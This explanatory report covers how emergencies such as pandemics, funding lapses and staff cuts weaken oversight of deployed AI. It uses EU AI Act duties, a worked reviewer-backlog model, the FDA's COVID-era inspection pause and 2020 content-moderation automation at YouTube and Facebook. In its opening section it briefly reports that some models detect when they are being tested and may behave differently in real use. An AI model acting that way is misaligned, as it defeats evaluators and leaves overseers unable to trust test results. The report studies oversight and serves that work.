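# How crises and emergencies weaken the oversight of deployed AI

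## What overseeing deployed AI takes, and how an emergency disrupts it

Overseeing deployed AI means checking AI systems that are already in use, and correcting, restricting or stopping them when they go wrong. Such systems include software that flags bleeding on a hospital's brain scans and models that score benefit claims for fraud. The overseers range from a nurse who overrules an alert to a regulator who fines a company. They need time, information, skill and legal powers, and a war, pandemic, cyberattack, financial panic or lapse in government funding can deprive them of any of these. The same event often increases use of the systems or exposes them to data unlike anything in their tests.

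Developers test AI systems before release, but Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* why that is not enough. They wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Tests mostly run in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

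### Who watches a system in use

Overseers monitor a system's operation and outputs and intervene when needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hospital tool that reads CT scans of the head and gives a probability of acute bleeding. A radiologist who spots a false alarm overrides it and corrects that patient's report. A clinical safety officer checks many cases for drift, a decline in the tool's accuracy since installation. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. These overseers work at different speeds, and the slower ones depend on what the faster ones notice and pass on.

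The developer and the state share oversight with the hospital. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out in fair detail who must do what for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit or policing. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, requires the developer to collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. Some of that data comes from the deployer, the organisation using the system. *Article 26*, in the same text, requires the deployer to assign oversight to trained people with real authority, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents. These duties do not apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in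 products that other EU safety law already covers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

National market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), they can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, though a separate regulator may do this for financial institutions or the police. Data protection authorities oversee only the use of personal data, but that covers most systems that make decisions about people. Only the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*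 (2026).

Some governments have institutes that test AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government department, tests leading systems before and after launch. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it can advise ministers and companies but cannot fine anyone. The US has a counterpart in the Commerce Department and a newer scheme under Executive Order 14409, issued by the president in June 2026. The scheme is voluntary and partly classified. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before the first trusted outside users get it. Because the scheme mostly concerns the period before release, it adds little to the oversight of systems already in use.

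### The recurring tasks and what they need

Monitoring means measuring a system while it runs. Rao and colleagues divide it into six kinds by what is measured: the system's function, its infrastructure, its interaction with people, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. Every kind needs data on what the system did and something to compare it with. Both are hard to get even in normal times. Logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure. The correct answers needed to score a system's outputs often arrive late or cost too much, and sometimes never arrive.

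In human review, a person checks individual outputs before or after they take effect. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires that this person be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to the habit of accepting whatever the system proposes (automation bias), override an output, and stop the system safely. This work takes skilled people's time, and a company cannot train a reviewer as fast as it can rent more computing power, which it can do within the hour. Participants in the NIST workshops named scaling human checks alongside rapid rollouts as a barrier.

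An audit is a planned examination of a system or organisation against set requirements. Auditors need documents, access to the system, sometimes a site visit, and some independence from the people they examine. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust compliance monitoring that companies mostly do internally. Audits are also easy to put off because nobody is urgently waiting for the result.

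Incident reporting depends on people at the deployer, the developer and the authority. The deployer tells the other two at once. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the developer must then report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which helps when its staff are overstretched. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which it can do only if it has staff available to read the report.

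Enforcement (fines and orders to fix or withdraw a system) requires legal powers and staff who are free to use them. *Article 70*, in the European Commission's text, requires member states to keep enough expert staff "permanently available" to their authorities and to report every two years on whether resources are adequate. It has no provision for an emergency that makes those experts unavailable.

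An overseer's capacity consists of its staff, skills, information, money and legal powers, but only what it can use at a given time counts. An expert on the payroll who is at home without network access adds nothing that day.

### Five routes from emergency to weaker oversight

1. Staff loss: overseers fall ill, go on furlough, lose their jobs or move to other work. A funding lapse sends an agency's software inspectors home.
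2. Diverted attention: overseers are at their desks, but the emergency takes their time and priority. In a bank run, the supervisor who was going to examine a lender's credit model spends the week on its cash position.
3. Lost access: overseers can no longer reach the site, data or records they need. Travel restrictions kept US drug inspectors out of foreign factories in 2020, and overdue inspections piled up.
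4. Relaxed rules: someone with authority waives, postpones or stops enforcing a check because of the emergency. A health ministry lets hospitals switch on a triage tool now and file the safety assessment in six months.
5. Changed conditions: people use the system much more, or different data reaches it, so that earlier tests no longer describe it. A fraud detector that learned from ordinary spending meets a lockdown in which everyone shops online.

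Lost access, relaxed rules and changed conditions weaken oversight in different ways. Gaube and colleagues separate what overseers need in order to notice a problem (the information is there, and people detect it and read it correctly) from what they need in order to act on it (they are able to intervene, and a workable intervention exists). Lost access takes away the information. Relaxed rules can remove the authority to act even when the information is still available. Changed conditions may be the hardest for overseers to spot, because they can all be at work, with full powers and full data, and still misjudge the system by comparing it with what used to be normal. One of these problems can also lead to another. For example, an inspectorate that cannot travel has a strong reason to ask for a waiver of the rule that requires visits.

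Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken, who study regulation at the London School of Economics, wrote in risk&regulation in 2019, before the pandemic, that emergencies "can quickly turn into emergencies for the regulators themselves". Regulators may have to redirect their effort towards people whom the emergency has newly made vulnerable, and decision-makers in crisis rooms get little information from the front line. Lodge and Mennicken also worried about how exceptional powers end, since such powers are convenient for sidelining opposition and somebody has to be able to switch them off. They argue from general experience, without measurements, and concede in their editorial for the same issue that the emergency powers of civilian regulators had been studied less than military ones. They also reserve the word "emergency" for threats to the survival of a whole system, which seems too narrow here,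 because a lapse in government funding can empty an inspector's office as thoroughly as a pandemic without threatening a whole system.

### A backlog, worked through

Staff loss and a surge in use are the easiest effects to quantify, because both lengthen the same queue. The office in this example is invented.

Suppose ten people review decisions that an AI system proposes. Each can handle 120 cases a day, so the office can handle 1,200, and 1,000 arrive. The spare capacity of 200 covers holidays and busy Mondays. Then an emergency removes 40% of the reviewers and raises arrivals by 30%. Capacity falls to 720 a day against 1,300 arrivals, so the backlog of overdue checks grows by 580 a day and reaches 17,400 after 30 days. On day 31 all the reviewers return and arrivals go back to normal, but the office can clear only 200 old cases a day. Clearing the backlog takes another 87 days, so a one-month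 emergency disrupts the office for nearly four months.

For the general case, let N be the number of reviewers, r the cases each handles per day, and A the normal daily arrivals. The emergency removes a share s of the reviewers, raises arrivals by a share g and lasts T days. Then:

Backlog = T × [(1 + g) × A − (1 − s) × N × r]

Days to clear it = Backlog ÷ (N × r − A)

If the square bracket is zero or negative, no backlog forms. If N × r is no larger than A, the backlog never clears.

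Shocks that arrive together do more harm than the same shocks apart. Staff loss alone would have left a backlog that took 42 days to clear, and the surge alone one that took 15, for a total of 57 days. Together they left one that took 87 days, because both shocks draw on the same spare capacity. The amount of spare capacity also matters a great deal. If each reviewer handled 105 cases a day instead of 120, the office would still keep up in normal times, with capacity for 50 more cases a day, and might even look efficient. But the same emergency would leave it with a backlog of 20,100 cases, which would take 402 days to clear. Proposals for reserve staff are based on this reasoning.

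The formula does not account for some cases being more urgent than others. If 50 of each day's 1,300 cases are urgent and the office can identify them, six reviewers can handle those first, and the 17,400 cases left over may do little harm. If the office cannot identify them and works in order of arrival, a dangerous case that arrives on day 30 waits about two weeks.

People also don't work at a constant rate and quality. Gaube and colleagues point out that humans are poor at long stretches of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. The six remaining reviewers could prevent any backlog by handling about 217 cases each in an eight-hour day, but that would cut the time per case from four minutes to a little over two. The reviews might then be worth very little, and there would be no growing queue to reveal the problem.

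Some checks cannot be postponed. A reviewer whose job is to stop a harmful output has to act before it takes effect, and a review 87 days later can only examine what happened.

### Telling the emergency apart from other causes

Checks can stop during an emergency for different reasons, though people tend to blame the emergency itself. The emergency may be the cause, for example if reviewers are ill or inspectors cannot travel. But someone may have cut the capacity for checks long before, so that the emergency only exposed the shortage. Or there may have been enough people and time, but someone in charge decided to drop the check.

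Suppose the invented office had 15 reviewers until a budget cut the year before. With 15, the same emergency would have left nine at work, handling 1,080 cases a day against 1,300. The backlog would have reached 6,600, and a spare capacity of 800 a day would have cleared it in a little over eight days. The cut turned an eight-day recovery into an 87-day one, and nobody would have noticed before the emergency, because ten reviewers could keep up with 1,000 cases a day. Without the emergency, there would have been no backlog either. The delay can't be cleanly divided into a percentage for each cause, but it is usually enough to work out what would have happened at the earlier staffing level.

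Suppose instead that all ten reviewers are at work and the budget has not been cut, but the director orders them to pass every case below a certain risk score without reading it. The order may be defensible in the circumstances, but it is a decision the director can be asked to justify.

The distinction matters for AI in particular because many of its overseers were thinly staffed to begin with. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming them, the Commission's list of national contact points for the AI Act covered eight of 27 member states, according to Marcelin. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported; the Commission had proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended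 at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The American testing centre is in a weaker position. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A new director lasted only days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. Four of the eight people who wrote the NIST study of monitoring had left the agency by the time it came out. If the centre misses something in the next emergency, its small budget and staff turnover will be part of the reason.

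The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress started asking why. The centre may have had too few staff or been told to stop, and outsiders can't tell which. The delay to the EU's duties for high-risk systems is much easier to classify, because legislators chose it without an emergency compelling them. In most cases, the evidence is in routine documents. Staffing figures from before the emergency show whether the capacity was already gone, and a dated order or waiver shows that someone decided to drop the check.

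## Drug factory inspections during COVID-19

In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped almost all its inspections of drug factories, mainly to protect its staff from COVID-19. The case doesn't involve AI, but its effects are unusually easy to follow because the FDA counted its inspections each month and auditors later reviewed the figures. The initial problem was lost access to factories, but much of the delay in recovering came from a shortage of investigators that began before the pandemic.

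The FDA carries out three kinds of drug factory inspection. A preapproval inspection checks a factory before the agency approves a new drug from it. A for-cause inspection follows up a complaint or an earlier violation. A surveillance inspection routinely checks a factory whose drugs are already on sale, and the FDA chooses those factories with a model that ranks them by risk. In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2019, the agency carried out about 1,700 inspections and had about 4,200 factories on its list. In May 2020, 74% of the factories making active ingredients for the American market were abroad.

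### The pause and the case for it

The FDA postponed most foreign inspections in early March 2020 and most domestic ones about a week later, keeping only those it judged "mission critical" case by case. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked the effects. Its health care director reported in *Drug Safety* (Denigan-Macauley, 2021) that the FDA carried out three foreign inspections between the announcement and 1 October, one each in Canada, Germany and India. It had done more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. It also carried out 52 domestic inspections, compared with about 400 in those months of earlier years. The FDA had planned roughly 1,500 surveillance inspections for fiscal 2020 and missed more than 1,000.

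Domestic inspections resumed in July 2020 wherever local infection rates allowed. In early December, only 49 US counties met the standard for routine surveillance inspections, and more than 3,000 did not. FDA staff based in China went back to work in October and did nine preapproval inspections by mid-January, but no surveillance inspections.

The FDA had good reasons to stop. Its investigators often travel alone on three-week trips to several factories, and in the spring of 2020 such trips could have endangered both them and the workers they visited. The agency also kept up its reviews. By October it had approved more than 600 drug applications that year and was beating its target of deciding 90% of applications on time. Giaquinto, Auchincloss and Schnedar, in *FDA Drug Manufacturing Oversight During Covid-19*, give the FDA's own figures for the first 12 months: of more than 13,500 applications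 for medical products, about 600 needed an inspection of some kind, and only 48 drug products, six of them mission critical, were late solely because nobody could inspect the factory. The agency also completed 90% of its domestic follow-ups at factories where it had already found serious violations.

It would be hard to argue that the FDA should have sent inspectors to India in April 2020, but its defence of the missed inspections is mostly about new drugs. Companies waiting for approval complain if an inspection is late, and the FDA has agreed deadlines with the industry. The agency therefore protected the inspections that had deadlines and gave up most of those for medicines people were already taking. Its officials told GAO that factories it had never inspected, or had not inspected for five years, posed significant risks to drug quality, but they could not say how large those risks were.

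### What the substitutes could find

When it announced the pause, the FDA said it had other ways to check drugs. It relied most on records requests. A 2012 law lets it demand documents from a factory before or instead of an inspection. Before the pandemic it had used this power mainly for ten factories in places with travel warnings, but in fiscal 2021 it carried out nearly 600 such reviews, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). Records can show that a manufacturer skipped a required test, and the FDA can block imports from a foreign company that refuses to send them. They are much less useful for finding dirty equipment or made-up test results. Factories sometimes sent the wrong documents or far too many, and a simple question could take several rounds of email. The FDA could accept a records review in place of some preapproval inspections, but never in place of a surveillance inspection.

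Reports from certain European regulators were the only substitute that the FDA fully accepted for surveillance inspections, because a qualified inspector had visited the factory. The FDA used more than 160 of them in fiscal 2020, up from about 100 the year before. It also began to accept European inspections of factories outside Europe, which mattered because India and China have more factories supplying the US than any other foreign countries. But European regulators had cut back their travel too, which limited how much their inspections could help during the pandemic. The FDA used about 30 of these reports in fiscal 2021 and fewer than five in fiscal 2023. The gap remained in fiscal 2025, when the FDA recognised 393 inspections by foreign regulators, none of them in India or China, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*.

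Between 1 March and 1 December 2020 the FDA put 64 foreign factories on import alert, notifying its staff that they had grounds to detain the factories' products at the border. Product sampling led to 54 of the alerts, records requests to nine, and a foreign regulator's report to one. In January 2021 the agency put all alcohol-based hand sanitiser from Mexico on alert because a high proportion of it contained methanol, which is toxic through the skin and can kill if swallowed.

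The substitutes did catch dangerous products, but how much they missed is harder to judge. Denigan-Macauley gives neither the number of samples nor an estimate of what inspectors would have found, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from the 54 alerts. A laboratory finds only the contaminants it tests for, and only in the batch it receives. A clean result reveals little about whether the factory's controls will keep the next batch clean, which is what a surveillance inspection mainly examines.

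The FDA did not issue guidance on remote video evaluations until April 2021, 13 months into the pause, and carried out only nine by the end of fiscal 2023, all for products whose makers wanted an approval or emergency authorisation. Wi-Fi was poor inside some factories, and staff in the US had to work at night to evaluate sites in Asia. The bigger problem was that the company controlled the camera. Participation is voluntary, so the FDA cannot punish a company for refusing to point the camera at a particular machine, though it could act if the company stopped an investigator on site from photographing that machine. In its budget requests for 2023, 2024 and 2025, the FDA asked for the power to require video evaluations.

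GAO concluded that these tools were useful but could not replace inspections fully or for long. That seems right, because apart from the European reports, they gave the FDA only what the company chose to send or show, or a finished product without a view of how it was made. FDA officials also told GAO that remote reviews take about as much of an investigator's time as inspections, excluding travel. Someone who audits an AI system from the developer's own logs, or by testing a sample of its outputs, has similarly limited evidence.

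### Why inspections were slow to return

The FDA resumed normal domestic inspections in July 2021 and began to resume foreign ones in March 2022. GAO gives these totals:

| Fiscal year | Foreign | Domestic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

Fiscal 2021 was the worst year for inspections, because fiscal 2020 had five normal months before the pause. In India, inspections fell from 305 in fiscal 2019 to nine in fiscal 2021.

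The 2023 total was 36% below that of fiscal 2019, the last full year before the pandemic, and 44% below the 1,917 inspections of fiscal 2016. The number had already fallen before the pandemic, which FDA officials attributed partly to vacancies. Reports from European regulators on factories in their own countries were an accepted substitute for some of the missing inspections. The FDA used almost 200 of these reports in fiscal 2023, about 100 more than in 2019, and the table doesn't include them. The increase accounts for perhaps a sixth of the drop of 606 inspections between 2019 and 2023.

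In fiscal 2021, 30% of FDA inspections of drug factories found problems serious enough for regulatory action, up from 13% in 2019. The FDA had dropped most routine visits and kept more of those prompted by complaints or past violations, which tend to turn up more problems, so the increase does not necessarily mean that factories got worse. Those percentages imply that the number of serious findings fell by about half, from roughly 220 to 110.

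The missed visits also changed which factories the FDA would inspect later. The agency gives priority to factories it has never inspected or has not inspected for five years, and the pause added to their number. In 2021 GAO estimated that if the postponements lasted through that fiscal year, these factories would fill 73% of the next year's surveillance list. That would leave 27% for the riskiest of the other factories, down from 70% in the fiscal 2020 plan. The backlog could therefore push some high-risk factories off the list, whereas in the invented office described earlier it only delayed checks. The FDA later planned shorter inspections of some low-risk factories, and in fiscal 2024 higher-risk factories' share of its inspection plan rose for the first time since the pandemic began.

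Officials blamed the low totals after 2022 on a shortage of investigators. *Challenges with FDA Inspections*, a summary of GAO's findings, reports that before the pandemic the FDA had 190 investigators based in the US and 58 vacancies, so nearly a quarter of the posts were unfilled. Hiring cut the vacancy rate to 9% by November 2021, although the FDA has since changed which posts it counts. By June 2024 the rate had risen to 16%. Over roughly that period, the agency hired 105 investigators and lost 105, out of about 230 posts. Most of those who left took other jobs within the FDA, often for the same pay.

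Filling a vacancy does not restore inspection capacity straight away, because a new investigator typically needs two to three years before inspecting foreign factories alone. In June 2024, 36% of the general pool of investigators did not have enough experience to do so. Experienced investigators also had to spend time training new hires.

The pandemic made FDA investigator jobs harder to fill. Other employers began to offer remote work. The FDA also relied more on European reports, so investigators made fewer trips to Europe and a larger share of their foreign travel was to India and China, where journeys were longer and conditions harder. China's COVID rules led three FDA staff to end their postings early, and by June 2024 seven of the nine investigator posts in China were vacant.

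The pandemic explains almost all of the pause in inspections, since even a fully staffed FDA would have kept its investigators home in April 2020. It explains less of the shortfall three years later, because the FDA could probably have recovered much faster once travel reopened if it had started with more experienced investigators.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US health department laid off more than 3,500 FDA employees and said the cuts did not affect inspectors. But inspectors told ProPublica that they had lost many of the people who arranged their trips. One said that they had lost nearly 70, that only about a third had been rehired, and that investigators could no longer visit as many factories. The department denied that inspections had suffered.

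The annual totals do not settle the dispute. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 1,248 surveillance and for-cause inspections in fiscal 2025, up from 972 in fiscal 2024. These figures leave out preapproval inspections, so they are not comparable with GAO's totals. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* gives a more comparable figure of more than 1,300 for fiscal 2019, which would mean the FDA is nearly back to its old level. But almost all of the increase in fiscal 2025 was in domestic inspections, which rose from 432 to 702, while foreign inspections rose only from 540 to 546. Some of the domestic increase may be due to the roughly 1,700 makers of medical gases, nearly all American, that the FDA's list of factories now includes. Half of fiscal 2025 also came before the layoffs, so the year's total only partly reflects their effect.

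The FDA has tried to learn more from its foreign inspections by making more of them unannounced. Before the pandemic, foreign factories usually had about 12 weeks' notice when the investigator came from the US, which gave them time to tidy up. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* (2026), report that 87% of the India office's inspections so far in fiscal 2026 were unannounced, up from 47% the year before. The China office's share rose from 19% to 61%.

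Staffing remains a problem. GAO had recommended a plan to address the travel and workload that drive investigators away, and its status page still lists the recommendation as open after the FDA's reply in March 2026. In November the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs across all its work, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. The same month it announced that it would test more prescription drugs. It had previously tested only occasional samples, according to Roy (2026), in *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*. The expansion came years after sampling had caught many problems in 2020.

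### What happened when pollution checks lapsed

These figures do not show whether anyone took a bad drug because the FDA had not inspected a factory. That would be hard to measure, since the FDA knows least about the factories it did not visit. The effect of missed inspections on pollution is easier to measure, because monitors keep recording pollution when inspections stop.

On 26 March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relaxed its rules, announcing that it would generally not seek penalties from companies that missed routine monitoring and reporting because of the pandemic. It reasoned that staff shortages and travel limits would keep companies and laboratories from doing the work. It still expected companies to obey the law where they reasonably could, and to document why when they did not. It ended the policy on 31 August. The FDA also relaxed its rules that March, letting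 companies sell antibody tests before it had reviewed them.

Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson (2021), in *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, compared counties with many plants on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of industrial sites that release toxic chemicals, with counties that had few. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts one group's change after the policy from the other's, so anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national fall in traffic, cancels out. They found that air pollution in the counties with more plants rose by 11.8% relative to the others. The air need not have become dirtier, because a 15% fall in pollution in counties with few plants and a 5% fall in counties with many would give about the same result. They also linked the extra pollution to 53% more COVID-19 cases and 10.6% more deaths.

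The study's main weakness is that the policy began at about the same time as the stay-at-home orders. The method works only if both groups of counties would otherwise have changed in the same way, and they may not have, because many factories kept running as essential businesses while offices elsewhere emptied. Counting plants also doesn't reveal which ones skipped monitoring or whether those plants polluted more. The estimates for cases and deaths are even less reliable, because the virus reached different places at different times and testing was uneven. A 53% rise in cases also looks too large to be explained by a 12% rise in pollution.

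The pollution estimate is still some evidence that companies behave differently when they expect fewer penalties, but it applies only loosely to drug factories. The EPA told companies in advance that it would enforce its rules less strictly, while the FDA kept its power to punish but stopped most inspections.

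## Content moderation after human reviewers were sent home in 2020

YouTube and Facebook sent many of their content reviewers home in the same month that the FDA stopped inspecting drug factories. The FDA had little that could replace its inspectors, but the two companies had software that could do part of the reviewers' work. Both companies also published quarterly figures, which give some idea of how the software performed with fewer people checking it.

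### What the reviewers did at YouTube

YouTube uses classifiers to find videos that may break its rules. These programs learn from labelled examples how to sort items into categories. Normally a classifier flags a video and a person decides whether to remove it, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). YouTube then trains the classifier on that decision. Its roughly 10,000 reviewers cleared millions of videos every quarter that the classifiers had wrongly flagged.

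Reviewers protected uploaders from the classifier's mistakes and helped engineers correct the classifier. Suppose it mistakes a knife-sharpening lesson for a violent video. If a reviewer clears the lesson, engineers gain an example of a harmless video with a knife in it. If the software removes the lesson without review, engineers don't learn of the mistake, and using the removal as a training example would teach the classifier to repeat it.

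Appeals replace some of this feedback, but only for videos whose owners complain, so they provide no examples of harmful videos that the classifier missed. The lost feedback probably matters most when people start posting new kinds of material, such as rumours about a new virus. Having fewer human decisions to learn from likely made YouTube's classifiers worse, but YouTube's account doesn't measure by how much. The effect on removals is much clearer.

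### Removing too little or too much

On 16 March 2020, YouTube (2020) told its users that it would rely more on technology and might remove some videos that broke no rules. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* explained that this could happen because automated systems are not always as accurate as human reviewers, or as good at fine distinctions.

YouTube later described two options. It could remove only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the software remove videos without review, which would catch more harmful videos but also remove more harmless ones.

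Suppose the software flags 1,000 videos, of which 600 break the rules. A full staff of reviewers removes those 600 and clears the rest. If only enough reviewers remain to check 300 videos, chosen at random, they remove about 180 rule-breaking videos and leave about 420 up. If the software instead removes everything it flags, it takes down all 600 rule-breaking videos, along with 400 that broke no rules.

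YouTube chose to remove too much, saying that responsibility was its top priority. It went furthest on violent extremism and child safety, where it knowingly accepted lower accuracy. There is a good case for that choice, because a mistaken removal can be reversed, unlike harm to a child. The choice also suited the company's business. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) point out in *Trading nuance for scale?* that platforms that depend on advertising want to limit content that could drive advertisers away.

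The company softened the policy in two ways. It did not issue a strike (a penalty against the uploader's channel) for a removal that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also put more staff and money into appeals. In effect, some human review now happened after removal instead of before it, and only if the uploader appealed.

### What the appeals reveal

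The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter after human reviewers were sent home. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the totals for both quarters, and Google (2022) gives comparable totals for a later, calmer quarter. The percentages are calculated from these totals.

| | Q1 2020 | Q2 2020 | Q3 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
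| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Share of appeals upheld | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Reinstated as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* puts first-quarter removals at 5.6 million, which is consistent with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. Removals for violent extremism rose faster, from about 260,000 to 921,000.

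Between the two quarters, appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000. Assuming the second quarter would otherwise have had the same number of appeals and reinstatements as the first, about three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeded, which is an unusually high rate. This is strong evidence that the software was removing many videos that a person would have left up.

Applying the 50% reinstatement rate for appealed videos to all 11.4 million removals would give 5.7 million mistakes, which is almost certainly too many, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. The 161,000 reinstatements are close to a minimum for the number of mistakes, because more than 97% of removals drew no appeal. Some uploaders would not have noticed the removal or thought it worth contesting, especially without a strike against their channel. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos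 last quarter using more automation* reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views.

The true number of mistakes could easily be several times the minimum. Reviewers normally cleared millions of flagged videos a quarter, but in this quarter many flagged videos never reached a reviewer. A better estimate of wrongful removals would have required people to check a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed. Finding the harmful videos that stayed up would have required a second sample, of videos still on the site.

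### Facebook removed less of some things and more of others

Facebook sent home all its contract reviewers in mid-March. Many were well enough to work but could not access the material, because some of it had to stay in the office "for safety, privacy and legal reasons", a spokesperson told The Intercept (2020). By late April, some full-time employees had taken over reviewing posts about child safety and self-harm, according to Lokmat Times (2020).

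The results varied by subject. These are the numbers of items that Facebook and its subsidiary Instagram acted on, mostly by removing them or covering them with a warning, as reported in Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

| Category | Q1 2020 | Q2 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
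| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 | −52% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, Rosen (2020), attributed the falls in self-harm and child exploitation enforcement to a shortage of reviewers. People had to judge much of this material, and their decisions also helped the software find identical or nearly identical copies, so with fewer people identifying the originals, the software had less to match. Hate speech enforcement rose because Facebook had extended its automated detection to more languages.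 Neither Facebook's explanation nor the hate speech figures fit Tubefilter's description of Facebook as a company that, in contrast to YouTube, chose to err on the side of removing less.

The self-harm figures probably exaggerate the effect of losing reviewers. The number of self-harm items Facebook acted on had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work for all but about two weeks. Some of the later fall was due to a recording error. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), when the company regained some reviewers in early September, it found that it had acted on some self-harm posts but recorded them as violent content.

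Instagram's recovery is better evidence that reviewers mattered. As more reviewers returned in the third quarter, its self-harm count rose back to 1.3 million and its child exploitation count to 1 million, Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*. Facebook also widened its ban on graphic self-harm content that quarter, so returning staff may not account for the whole increase.

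Appeals on Facebook nearly disappeared. Users could say they disagreed with a decision, but the company warned them it probably wouldn't review the post again. It did review many of these complaints and restored some posts, but it left the complaints out of its appeal figures until 2022. Outsiders therefore can't calculate even an imperfect success rate for Facebook appeals, as they can from YouTube's figures. In the second quarter, Facebook restored without an appeal more than half a million posts it had removed as terrorist content, so it was finding some mistakes by other means.

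Facebook also lost some of its ability to measure the harmful content it missed. It normally estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, by having people label a sample of what users see. In the second quarter it did not do this for violent content or adult nudity, because it prioritized removing harmful posts over measurement. For self-harm, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives only an upper limit, fewer than five views in every 10,000. Prevalence could have risen several times over without reaching that limit. Prioritizing removals was reasonable in an emergency, but it meant that nobody could tell how well the emergency arrangement worked.

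### When people came back

YouTube was bringing reviewers back by September 2020. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the software had been less precise than people, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). He said people were especially useful for judging hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. YouTube did not say how many reviewers had returned. By the third quarter of 2022, removals were back to about their earlier level, and the share of successful appeals was well below that of early 2020.

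Facebook's return was more gradual. A few contractors volunteered to go back to the office in the spring, and by August many were reviewing from home. In November the company said its review capacity was still reduced. The Week's *Facebook moderators say they're being forced to return to the office* reported that some moderators were by then protesting against orders to return, although Facebook said most reviewers were working from home. Remote work could restore more of Facebook's capacity than the FDA's, but the most sensitive material was the hardest to move to people's homes.

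### Automated decisions as normal practice

Large platforms now make most of their moderation decisions automatically. EU law requires them to file a statement of reasons for each decision. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million of these statements from eight platforms, covering four months from September 2023, and found that software made the vast majority of the decisions. TikTok filed more than half of the statements, so the total is weaker evidence about the other platforms, and the platforms reported the data themselves. YouTube still combined mostly automated detection with some human review.

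Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since automated more of its moderation. AI did half of its content review by June 2026, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) reported that Meta planned to raise the share to nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The new systems are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can handle context that the classifiers of 2020 could not. Meta (2026) said that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

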